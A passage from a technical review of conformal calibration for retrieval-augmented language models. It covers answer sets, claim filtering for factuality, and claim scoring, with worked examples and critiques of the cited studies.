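3. A second cut-off applies to this confidence. Calibration uses answers written from the most relevant passage, so that the correct group gets through with probability at least $1-\alpha_G$.
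4. The system returns every group that gets through for any passage.

The final set can miss the correct answer only if the filter dropped the right passage, or if the correct answer from that passage fell below the second cut-off. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

$$P(\text{correct answer missing}) \le \alpha_R + \alpha_G .$$

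If retrieval and generation each fail with probability at most 5%, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%. The two failures don't need to be independent. If they are, the bound on the total error falls only slightly, from 10% to $1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%$.

The larger waste comes from counting every lost passage as a lost answer, because the model may still answer correctly from another passage or from its training. Li and colleagues found that coverage was close to the target when they credited only answers drawn from the annotated passage, but usually above it when they credited answers from any passage. In the second case, the sets were larger than necessary.

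The 10% can be split between retrieval and generation in any proportion. If the retriever ranks well, allowing it only a small error rate adds few passages, so generation can have most of the 10%. Li and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation on 300 questions to search for the split that gave the smallest sets on average, then calibrated that split on 300 other questions. The guarantee still holds because the search does not use the calibration questions.

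The table gives the average number of distinct answers per question with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Dataset | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 90% target, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

Li and colleagues report that the search made the sets 16.2% smaller on average for the 80% and 90% targets. At 90%, however, the set sizes in the table varied between random seeds by about as much as the search reduced them, or more. Llama-2-7B did much worse on TriviaQA, where the average set grew from 15 answers at the 80% target to 118 at 90%. Both models are old, and a stronger one should produce fewer distinct answers in its 30 attempts.

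The proof assumes that the right passage is among the retriever's top 20 and that at least one of the 30 attempts is correct. Li and colleagues tested the method only on questions that met both conditions. Their own BioASQ retriever put a relevant passage in the top 20 for 75.7% of test questions, so across all questions a 90% guarantee falls to at most $0.757 \times 0.9$, or 68%. As a partial fix, they propose using a classifier to predict when the model can't answer even from the right passage, and adding "I do not know" to the set based on a calibrated cut-off. This doesn't help when the retriever has missed the passage.

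### What a user can do with a set of answers

Li and colleagues give the example of a question about who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. The ordinary pipeline returned three wrong names. The calibrated set contained the correct answer, James Mason, along with Judy Garland, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. This is a useful shortlist for a researcher who can look up five names, but it gives a person who wants one answer no guaranteed way to choose.

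A large set also indicates that the system is unsure. However, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the answers shown if the system answers only when the set contains a single answer and abstains otherwise. Suppose 20% of questions produce a single answer, and the set fails on 10% of all questions, all of them within that 20%. Half of the answers shown would then be wrong, although the 90% guarantee holds.

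Sets also take a lot of computation to produce. Li and colleagues typically used about 15 passages per question, and with 30 attempts per passage, that makes about 450 generated answers per question.

### Calibrating on the final output

Suppose the retriever misses the evidence for 10% of questions, but the model still answers half of those correctly. When the evidence is present, the model errs on 4% of questions. The overall error rate is $0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.04 = 8.6\%$, while adding the two stage errors gives 14%. Calibration on final answers measures the 8.6% directly, needs no passage labels, and works the same way for any number of stages.

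But a single figure for the final output doesn't identify the faulty stage. Another system could reach the same 8.6% with a perfect retriever and a model that misreads passages, and would need a different fix. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* calibrates only the claims that remain after up to three rounds of retrieval. At a 95% target, the filter deleted at least 69% of the claims in every configuration, and the threshold alone can't show which round was at fault. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* avoids the problem by assuming a retriever that always supplies sufficient text.

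Separate calibration also reduces the recalibration needed after some changes. In TRAQ, a new retriever requires only a new passage cut-off, because the answer cut-off was calibrated on the correct passages. A threshold on the final output must be recalibrated after any change. A reasonable compromise is to calibrate on the final answer and measure retrieval separately on a labelled sample. This measurement needs no share of the error budget as long as it doesn't influence the threshold.

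*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies final-output calibration to whole configurations of a system. A configuration fixes how many examples the system retrieves, how many outputs it generates, and how much those outputs must differ. The "generation risk" is the average of a loss between 0 and 1, in this case 1 − ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that an output shares, in order, with a reference text. If the system generates several outputs, only the best one counts.

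For a given configuration, the method inverts the Learn then Test p-value to find an upper limit on the risk, above which the observed calibration losses would be implausibly low. For example, an average loss of 0.80 on 1,000 calibration examples gives a limit of about 0.82 with 90% confidence. If the user instead sets a target risk, the method tests every candidate configuration against it, with a Bonferroni correction, and returns those that pass.

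This is a valid bound on the whole pipeline, but ROUGE-L doesn't measure truth. It can give a high score to an answer with one wrong date and a low score to a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

Kang and colleagues tested four tasks: writing email subject lines, building sentences from given words, and writing two kinds of text from structured data. The retrieved items were worked examples to imitate, not evidence, and none of the tasks was question answering. On email subject lines, retrieving five examples lowered the limit from 0.953 to 0.836 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.889 to 0.772 for Llama-2-13B. With one example, the limit for Llama-2-7B rose slightly, to 0.957.

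### When retrieval provably lowers the bound

Kang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, retrieval lowers the certified limit with high probability. A retriever that is consistently better than chance will mostly find examples with the same meaning as the query if the knowledge base has enough examples of each kind. The model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of its input, gives those examples some weight and so moves the output towards the right answer. This reduces the calibration loss, which lowers the limit.

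The theorem covers a single-layer transformer and treats each retrieved example as one token, whereas real models have dozens of layers and passages run to hundreds of tokens. The guarantee is also weak when the system retrieves few examples. Even with a very large knowledge base, the guaranteed probability of an improvement is at most $1 - 25/(16N)$ for $N$ retrieved examples. This is 69% for five examples and negative for one, so retrieving a single example carries no guarantee.

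A deeper problem is that the conditions seem to contradict each other. Let $d^+$ be the smallest attention weight that an example with the query's meaning receives. The theorem requires $N > 2/d^+$, so each such example has a weight above $2/N$. The proof also needs at least half of the $N$ examples to share the query's meaning, so their weights would add up to more than 1. But attention weights in a standard transformer add up to exactly 1, so the conditions can't all hold as stated. The measured limits are better evidence that retrieval helps, and a team can compute the limit with and without retrieval on its own data.

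### A bound that allows for some shift

C-RAG's other main result covers deployment queries that differ from the calibration queries. The user names the largest difference to allow for, as a Hellinger distance $\rho$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $\hat R$ be the average calibration loss and $\hat V$ its variance across examples. Write $s = 1-(1-\rho^2)^2$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $\rho$ does. The method replaces $\hat R$ with

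$$\hat R + s\,(1-\hat R) + 2\sqrt{s\,(1-s)\,\hat V}$$

plus terms for sampling error, and computes the limit from that. The result applies to any loss between 0 and 1.

The earlier system, which errs on 5% of everyday queries and 55% of obscure ones, or 10% overall, shows how far the bound can exceed the true error rate. If the share of obscure queries doubles from 10% to 20%, the Hellinger distance is 0.10 and the true error rate rises to 15%. The formula gives a limit of 20%, which the sampling terms raise to about 35% with 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence. If the share rises to about 32%, the distance is 0.20 and the true error rate is 21%, while the formula gives 33% before any sampling terms.

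The limit is loose because it covers every shift of that size, including one where the system starts to fail on familiar queries. In the experiments, the limit remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. Kang and colleagues created those shifts by reweighting test examples, so they knew the distance exactly. In deployment, the team has to supply $\rho$, and it can't tell from a log of unlabelled queries whether the chance of an error on each query has changed.

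### Skipping retrieval when the model already knows

Some systems retrieve only when they need to. In *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold $t_1$, the system retrieves documents and tries again. If the new answer's uncertainty is above $t_2$, the system abstains. The aim is to limit selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those given.

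Calibrating the two thresholds separately is stricter than necessary because each branch has to meet the limit alone. Suppose 15% of 200 answers from memory are wrong and 8% of 800 answers with retrieval are wrong. The combined error rate is 9.4%, which meets a 10% limit, but separate calibration would reject the threshold for answers from memory.

Jia and colleagues test pairs of thresholds on a grid. For each pair, they count the answers given and the errors among them on the calibration set, and compute a binomial p-value. They choose a starting pair using a separate 40% of the calibration data and give it the whole failure probability $\delta$. When a pair passes, its share of $\delta$ moves to the neighbouring pairs with slightly looser thresholds. The system uses the passing pair that answers the most questions.

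The table shows how many correct answers each method gave with Llama-3.2-3B, at the strictest limit tested on each dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA, 11% limit | SQuAD v2, 11% limit | Natural Questions, 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 988 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |
| Always retrieve | 1,390 | 1,546 | 489 |
| Both, calibrated stage by stage | 1,028 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |
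| Both, calibrated jointly | 1,643 | 1,484 | 447 |

Joint calibration beat stage-by-stage calibration on all three datasets. But always retrieving gave more correct answers on SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, where this model could answer few questions from memory, so that simpler pipeline is worth testing before building a cascade.

The same procedure can cap the use of retrieval. Each pair gets one p-value for errors and one for retrieval, and passes only if the larger p-value is small enough, so $\delta$ doesn't have to be divided between the two tests. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and a 20% cap, the share of questions answered with retrieval fell from 36% to 17%, while the number of correct answers fell only from 2,738 to 2,692.

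However, the reported retrieval rates appear to leave out questions on which the system retrieved documents and then abstained. With Llama-3.2-3B and the same cap, the reported rate is 12.8%, but the model answered only 53.2% of questions from memory. Under the cascade's rules, the other 46.8% must have triggered retrieval, which is far above the cap. The cost comparison also excludes the computation needed for the uncertainty scores.

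The guarantee needs the same kind of data as Learn then Test. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that such certificates also do not guarantee a minimum answer rate, so a system could satisfy one while abstaining on nearly every query.

### Dividing the budget across turns

Harder questions may need several rounds of searching and reasoning, and the system has to decide when to stop. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called MiCP. After each turn, the model answers the question 15 times. If the answers agree closely enough, the system stops and returns the set of answers from all turns so far that appeared often enough. If it runs out of turns, it adds "Can't Answer" to the set.

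The main danger is that the model agrees on a wrong answer and stops too soon. Each turn $t$ therefore has its own error level $\alpha_t$ for stopping before the right answer has appeared. With $c_t$ for the share of active questions that the model can answer at turn $t$, and $c$ for the share of all questions whose right answer appears at any turn, the levels must satisfy

$$\sum_t (1-c_t)\,\alpha_t \le (1-c)\,\alpha .$$

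If the right answer never appears for 40% of questions and $\alpha = 0.10$, the system may stop prematurely on at most 4% of all questions. Zhou and colleagues chose how to divide this 4% among the turns by a grid search on 300 questions, then calibrated on another 300 and tested on 300 more. Giving early turns a larger share makes the system stop sooner.

MiCP also filters passages, with a fixed error level of 10%, but this error level doesn't add to $\alpha$ as it would in TRAQ. The guarantee counts "Can't Answer" as a success whenever none of the model's attempts is right. If the filter drops a necessary passage, the system may become unable to answer the question, but the guarantee still holds. In the example above, a 90% guarantee ensures only that the set contains the right answer for about half of all questions.

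The proof also has a gap, because the stopping thresholds and the final cut-off come from the same 300 calibration questions. The final cut-off depends on where those questions stopped, so exchangeability no longer holds exactly. The effect in practice is probably small, since measured coverage met the target in nearly every test.

With a limit of three turns, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.78 turns on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates, and 2.56 on HotpotQA. GPT-4o-mini used all three on Natural Questions, so adaptive stopping saved no turns. The average set size across targets from 75% to 95% ranged from about 2 answers for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA to 43 for Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, which is too many for most users to check.

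## Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Few people would read a set of forty candidate answers, even if it contained the right one. Claim filtering instead gives the user a single answer in ordinary prose, without the claims most likely to be false. Mohri and Hashimoto call the resulting guarantee conformal factuality and derive it by treating a piece of text as a kind of prediction set.

### Correctness as entailment

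The definition starts from a reference $y^*$, a text the team trusts, such as an annotated answer, a Wikipedia page or the current staff handbook. An output $y$ is correct if the reference entails it, written $y^* \Rightarrow y$, meaning that $y$ must be true if $y^*$ is. Suppose the reference says that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. It doesn't entail the answer "Louisville, Kentucky", but it does entail the vaguer answer "Kentucky".

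Every output $y$ defines a set, $E(y) = \{y' : y' \Rightarrow y\}$, of all the statements that imply it. The set for "Kentucky" includes Hodgenville, Louisville and every other place in the state. The reference belongs to $E(y)$ exactly when $y$ is correct, so a method that covers the reference with probability $1-\alpha$ also returns a correct output with that probability. The method doesn't have to list the set. A vaguer output has a larger set, so replacing a specific answer with a vaguer one has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set.

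Let $F_t(x)$ be the output for query $x$ at strictness $t$. The conformal score is, as before, the lowest strictness from which the output is correct and stays correct:

$$r(x, y^*) = \inf\{t : y^* \Rightarrow F_j(x) \text{ for every } j \ge t\}.$$

The strictest setting must produce an output that asserts nothing, because every reference entails that. If the pairs of queries and references are exchangeable, and split conformal prediction sets the threshold $\hat q$ from these scores, then

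$$P\big(Y^*_{n+1} \Rightarrow F_{\hat q}(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof uses the same ranking argument. If no scores are tied and each stricter output has a larger entailment set, the usual upper limit of $\frac{1}{n+1}$ above the target also holds.

Mohri and Hashimoto make an answer less specific by deleting claims, because asking a model for a series of ever vaguer answers is awkward. A filter drops the low-rated claims, and another model call merges the rest into prose. The guarantee applies to the merged text only if merging neither adds nor loses a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto instructed GPT-4 to add nothing, and they suggest showing users the separate claims so that they can check. The same assumption reduces the labelling work, since an annotator can label each claim once instead of judging every possible filtered answer.

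### A worked threshold

Suppose an answer has five claims. The scorer rates them 0.92 (true), 0.81 (true), 0.64 (false), 0.55 (true) and 0.30 (false), and the system keeps claims rated above the threshold.

| Threshold | Ratings of the claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.55, 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.30 to just under 0.55 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.55 to just under 0.64 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 | 1 |
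| 0.64 to just under 0.81 | 0.92, 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.81 to just under 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.92 or higher | None | 0 |

The conformal score is 0.64, the highest rating given to a false claim. The true claim rated 0.55 is removed because the scorer ranked it below a false one.

Suppose this answer and eight others form the calibration set, with conformal scores of 0, 0, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.51, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.86. The two zeros belong to answers with no false claims. For an error level of 0.30, the rank is $\lceil 10 \times 0.7 \rceil = 7$, so the threshold is the seventh score, 0.64. For 0.20 it is the eighth, 0.70, and for 0.10 the ninth, 0.86. The filter compares each claim's rating with the threshold and has no information about whether the claim is true. If a new answer had claims rated 0.90, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.50, the filter would keep three of them at an error level of 0.30, two at 0.20 and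 one at 0.10.

A user who can tolerate some errors may prefer a weaker condition, for instance that at least 70% of the kept claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto prove the corresponding guarantee by redefining the conformal score as the lowest threshold from which the share of true claims stays at or above the required level. This change does not always lower the score. In the five-claim answer, a threshold of 0.30 keeps four claims, three of them true, which meets the 70% condition. But a threshold of 0.55 keeps three claims, only two of them true, so the conformal score is still 0.64. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the gains from the weaker condition were small.

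### The first results, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method in 2024 on GPT-4 without retrieval, using 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. They labelled all the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported it.

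Only about a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed roughly a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth. At an 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the filter usually shortened answers rather than emptying some and leaving others intact.

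One MATH problem was to evaluate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and gave $3i$. The filter removed that step and left $i + i^{-25} + i$, which is correct but unfinished.

These experiments were small and used a model that is now long out of date. Each calibration half had 25 inputs, and measured factuality varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine points. The experiments showed that the method can work with a few dozen labelled examples, at least when the scorer is reasonably good.

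### Scoring claims against retrieved documents

A retrieval-augmented system has evidence at hand that GPT-4 lacked in those tests. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, use it to score the claims. Their method, Conformal-RAG, compares the text embeddings of the query $x$, each retrieved document $d$ and each claim $c$:

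$$R(c) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{d} \; \mathrm{sim}(x,d)\,\mathrm{sim}(c,d)\Big),$$

where sim is cosine similarity. A claim gets a high score if it resembles a document that itself resembles the query. With a query–document similarity of 0.8 and a claim–document similarity of 0.7, the product is 0.56. Calibration then proceeds as before, except that GPT-4o labels the claims, with the reference answer and the retrieved documents in view.

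The score measures closeness of topic, so true statements can score low. One test question was how soon after a cocktail a person can take Tylenol. The answer included the true claim that no exact waiting time exists, but this was removed because it scored 0.231, below the 0.257 threshold for a 75% target. A claim about advice from Britain's National Health Service scored 0.472 and stayed. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the removed claim was less relevant. Keeping a false claim is a more worrying error, and it could happen because a sentence with a wrong date may resemble its source almost as closely as a correct one does.

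With GPT-4o as the generator, Conformal-RAG met an 85% target on FActScore while removing 8.9% of claims. The baseline, which applied Mohri and Hashimoto's method to answers written without retrieval, also met the target but removed 86.8%.

The baseline lacks documents both when it writes answers and when it scores claims, so the comparison changes two things at once. More accurate answers before filtering could alone account for much of the gap. If 85% of a system's unfiltered answers contain no false claim, most of the conformal scores sit at the lowest possible value and the threshold falls there too. The system then deletes next to nothing, so even a random scorer would look excellent. Feng and colleagues saw measured factuality level off above the target in many cases, which they attribute to retrieval leaving few false claims to remove.

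To separate the two effects, a team would have to score the same answers with and without the documents. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, by Yi Chen and colleagues, comes close to doing this. On FActScore and Natural Questions, giving Qwen3 models a reference text greatly increased the share of unfiltered answers with enough correct information to answer the question. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept gpt-5-nano's answers to MATH problems fixed and varied only what the scorer, Qwen3-4B, could read. It kept more of the true claims when it had the reference. So documents help with both writing answers and scoring claims, though neither test shows how much each effect contributes to the 78-point gap between Conformal-RAG and its baseline.

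### Answers built from several retrievals

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh apply the same score to answers that draw on up to three rounds of retrieval. After each round, a model rewrites the search query based on what it has found. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, and each model also labelled the claims in its own answers. A response counts as fully supported if every kept claim is labelled "supported". This tests whether the claims agree with the reference and the retrieved text, not whether they are true.

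Without filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of responses were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.80% and 97.20%, which met the target. But it kept only 4.41–31.09% of the claims, and only 9.70–51.40% of responses still contained any claims.

| Model and dataset, 95% target | Claims kept | Non-empty responses | Non-empty responses that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
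| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8.35% | 22.00% | 90.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 14.94% | 31.90% | 92.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28.17% | 51.40% | 93.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5.16% | 10.80% | 78.48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4.41% | 9.70% | 71.72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31.09% | 48.43% | 95.05% |

The most troubling result is for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Overall, 96.43% of its responses met the condition, mostly because they were empty. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty responses from 64.60% to 9.70%, but the fully supported share of those responses rose only from 70.28% to 71.72%. The share of kept claims with support fell from 87.12% to 82.10%. On these questions, the highest-scoring claims were no more reliable than the rest, so a stricter threshold removed more claims without making the remaining ones more reliable.

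The share of non-empty answers that are fully supported may be lower than 71.72%. If 3.57% of all answers contain an unsupported claim and 9.70% are non-empty, then about 37% of the non-empty answers contain an unsupported claim and 63% are fully supported. The two figures probably differ because Rehman and Yeh average the rate over 100 random splits, so a split with one non-empty answer counts as much as a split with six. The estimate rests on about three non-empty answers per split.

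The calibration sets were also very small, with 30 questions each. The rank for a 95% target is therefore $\lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, which makes the threshold the largest of the 30 conformal scores. The expected rate is then $30/31$, or 96.8%, and the six results are close to it. Any target between about 93.6% and 96.7% would give the same threshold. A larger sample would make the threshold more stable and bring the expected rate down from nearly 97% to about 95%, which should save some content, but it wouldn't help if the scorer can't rank the claims.

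Multi-hop retrieval doesn't seem to be the main problem. With a single retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA kept 11.10% of its claims at the 95% target and returned something for 20.97% of questions, much like the multi-hop figures. The score does have an obvious weakness on chained questions, though, because it is multiplied by the similarity between the document and the original question. If someone asks where the director of a film was born, the director's biography may not resemble the question, which would lower the score of any claim drawn from it.

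### Measures that expose empty successes

Because empty responses inflate response factuality, Chen and colleagues propose several measures to set beside it. The first is the non-empty rate, $N$. The second is factuality among non-empty responses, which they call non-vacuous empirical factuality. When response factuality is at least $1-\alpha$, simple arithmetic gives a floor for the second:

$$P(\text{no false claim} \mid \text{non-empty}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

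At $\alpha = 0.05$ and a non-empty rate of 50%, the floor is 90%. At a non-empty rate of 9.70%, it is only 48%, and if the rate falls to 5% or below, the guarantee provides no floor above zero for the answers people see.

They also report "power", the average share of true claims that survive. Power is more informative than the retention rate, which also falls when the filter correctly deletes false claims. The five-claim answer at a threshold of 0.64 has a retention rate of 40% but keeps two of its three true claims, so its power is 67%.

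All of these measures count claims but don't measure whether the remaining claims answer the question. If the user wanted the fact in the deleted claim at 0.55, the two remaining claims are accurate but don't help. Chen and colleagues therefore define sufficient correctness as the share of responses that contain enough correct information, judged against the reference, to work out the answer. A low value may be due to the original answers, because a filter can't add information. Conditional sufficient correctness is the share of responses sufficient before filtering that remain sufficient afterwards. If 80% of answers are sufficient before filtering and 48% afterwards, the conditional figure is 60%, so filtering made 40% of the sufficient answers insufficient.

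In tests on FActScore, every scorer kept few true claims at high factuality targets. Larger scoring models didn't reliably do better, and small entailment models matched or beat them.

### When one claim depends on another

Deleting claims one at a time makes sense for a biography, where claims about a person's birthplace and career don't depend on each other. In an argument, deleting a step can remove the support for a later one. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the proof that $\sqrt 2$ is irrational, where the claim that $p^2$ is even makes sense only if the claim that $p^2 = 2q^2$ is kept.

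*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) replaces correctness with a stricter condition. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each one can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each threshold, the system drops the doubtful claims, then every claim that depends on a dropped one. Calibration finds how far the threshold can be relaxed before the remaining claims stop being coherently factual.

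Suppose the claim rated 0.81 in the five-claim answer depends on the one rated 0.55. At a threshold of 0.64, the ordinary filter keeps the claims rated 0.92 and 0.81, but the graph filter also has to drop the 0.81 claim because the claim it depends on is removed. To limit such losses, one of the scorers in the paper averages a claim's rating with the median rating of the claims that depend on it. The weaker claim then scores $(0.55 + 0.81)/2 = 0.68$, so the graph filter keeps both claims at the same threshold.

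The method guarantees that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of responses contain no false claim and no unsupported step. If annotators judge coherence directly, this guarantee holds even when the graph is wrong, though a bad graph causes more content to be removed. Labelling takes less work if annotators trust the graph instead, and labels made that way still gave the guaranteed rates on MATH when the researchers checked by judging coherence directly.

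On GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter did not meet this stricter standard. GPT's initial error rate on the problems was 28%. When it had to fill in the gaps in filtered solutions, the error rate fell to 10% with coherent fragments from a 95% target, but only to 26% with fragments from the ordinary filter.

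At a 90% target, however, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same as for the ordinary filter. Coherence made partial arguments easier to follow but no more likely to reach the correct answer. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing dependency graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for FActScore biographies were nonsensical because the facts in a biography have no natural order of dependence. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested mathematics and word problems, so a benefit for answers that reason across several documents is plausible but unmeasured.

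### Choosing another answer instead of cutting one

A filter can only remove claims from the answer it receives, even when the model would have written a better one on a second attempt. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates the choice among complete answers. The "posterior" is the model's distribution of answers, restricted to those that score well enough.

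The system writes 20 answers to a question. A scorer rates each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are right, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. The system discards answers that score below a threshold $\tau$ and picks at random from the rest, with a built-in chance of saying "I don't know". If a share $s$ of the answers survives and the abstention option has weight $\beta$, then

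$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,s}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the system abstains 10% of the time even on the easiest questions, where all 20 answers survive. It abstains 53% of the time if two survive and always if none does. The product also disadvantages long answers. For example, ten claims at 0.95 give 0.60, slightly less than the 0.61 from three claims at 0.85.

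To calibrate, Emmenegger and colleagues label all 20 answers to every calibration question and compute, for each threshold, the chance that the system would return an answer containing a false claim. That chance can rise as the threshold gets stricter, if a correct answer drops out before a wrong one. For each threshold, they therefore use the highest chance at that threshold or any stricter one, and apply conformal risk control. They guarantee that the returned answer contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, on average over queries and over the random choice. Abstaining counts as correct, just as an empty response does for a filter.

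Posterior sampling was compared with claim filtering on Llama-3.3-70B, using GPT-4o to score and GPT-5.4 to label. On MATH, the filter returned incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target reached about 60%. Posterior sampling did better, and the solutions it returned were more often complete as the target rose. The filter deletes claims from most answers, while posterior sampling abstains on hard questions and returns complete answers to easy ones.

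The results for biographies were less clear-cut. Compared with the filter's answers, those that weren't abstentions had more claims and lost less quality at strict targets, but were slightly less likely to be entirely true. With abstentions included, the GPT-5.4 judge preferred the filter because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal, though someone who acts on the answer might prefer the refusal. Another drawback is that calibration requires labelling 12,640 texts (20 versions of each of 632 biographies). The model did not use retrieval when writing in either task.

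### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

The methods so far treat one false claim in a long answer as a complete failure, so they delete a lot. *CiteGuard* (ICML 2026) instead limits the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsupported claims among those the system keeps (counted as zero if it keeps none). This loss can rise as a filter gets stricter, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. CiteGuard therefore treats the problem as testing many hypotheses at once.

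For each claim, the null hypothesis is that the evidence does not support it. A standard way to compute a conformal p-value is to count how many of the $n$ unsupported calibration claims score at least as high as the new claim, add one, and divide by $n+1$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and keeps the claims with the $k$ lowest p-values.

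Suppose five claims have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.40, and $\alpha = 0.10$. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is within its limit and the last two are not, so the system keeps the first three claims. Benjamini–Hochberg needs the p-values to be independent or related in a favourable way, which is doubtful for claims that come from one answer and share documents. CiteGuard can also use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any dependence but divides each limit by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. That divisor is 2.28 for five claims, so the system would keep no claims in this example.

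On FEVER and Natural Questions, CiteGuard lowered the false-discovery rate from 28–31% to below 10% at $\alpha = 0.10$ and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. This retention isn't directly comparable to the 4–31% of claims that survived in the multi-hop tests, because the guarantees are very different. If a system returns 100 answers of ten claims each, a claim filter with $\alpha = 0.10$ allows about ten of those answers to contain anything false. A false-discovery rate of 10% allows about 100 unsupported claims in total, and each answer could contain one. That may be acceptable to a researcher who checks each citation, but probably not to a patient who reads one answer about a drug dose.

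## How claims are scored and labelled

A claim filter relies on a score for every claim and, for calibration claims only, a label that records whether the claim is true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses an uncertainty score for filtering and a separate factuality function, such as an entailment model, for labelling. Labelling errors can break the guarantee, whereas a poor scorer makes the filter remove more content than necessary.

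### Two scorers with the same guarantee

Even a poor scorer gives a valid threshold, because the proof uses only the order of the conformal scores.

Suppose a calibration set has four answers with eleven claims, eight true and three false, and two scorers rate all of them.

| Answer | Scorer A, true claims | Scorer A, false claim | Scorer B, true claims | Scorer B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
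| 1 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0.75 | None | 0.40, 0.95 | None |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.55 |

For $\alpha = 0.20$ the rank is $\lceil 5 \times 0.8 \rceil = 4$, so the threshold is the highest rating of any false claim, which is 0.50 for scorer A and 0.90 for scorer B. With either scorer, a new answer has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim after filtering. But scorer A keeps seven of the eight true claims in the table, and scorer B keeps one.

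Scorer B's threshold comes from a single bad rating, the 0.90 in answer 2. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to this sensitivity to individual ratings. Their filter multiplies the ratings together as it goes down the ranked claims and stops when the product falls below the threshold, so no single rating decides the outcome. They prove that the share of true claims kept depends on how close the ratings are to the real probabilities, so they combine ratings from several language models.

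A valid threshold can still fail to separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones, as an experiment on whole answers shows. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) calibrated a detector to flag 95% of unfaithful answers, using a mix of embedding similarity, entailment and word-level similarity. On Natural Questions, where the unfaithful answers were swapped in from other questions, the detector flagged 95.8% of them and none of the faithful answers. On HaluEval, which contains subtler errors written by ChatGPT, it flagged 94.5% of the unfaithful answers and every faithful one. With the target lowered to 80%, it flagged 81% of the unfaithful answers and 90% of the faithful ones, which is worse than choosing at random. The errors were detectable, since GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of them when asked directly and wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers.

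### Four sources of ratings

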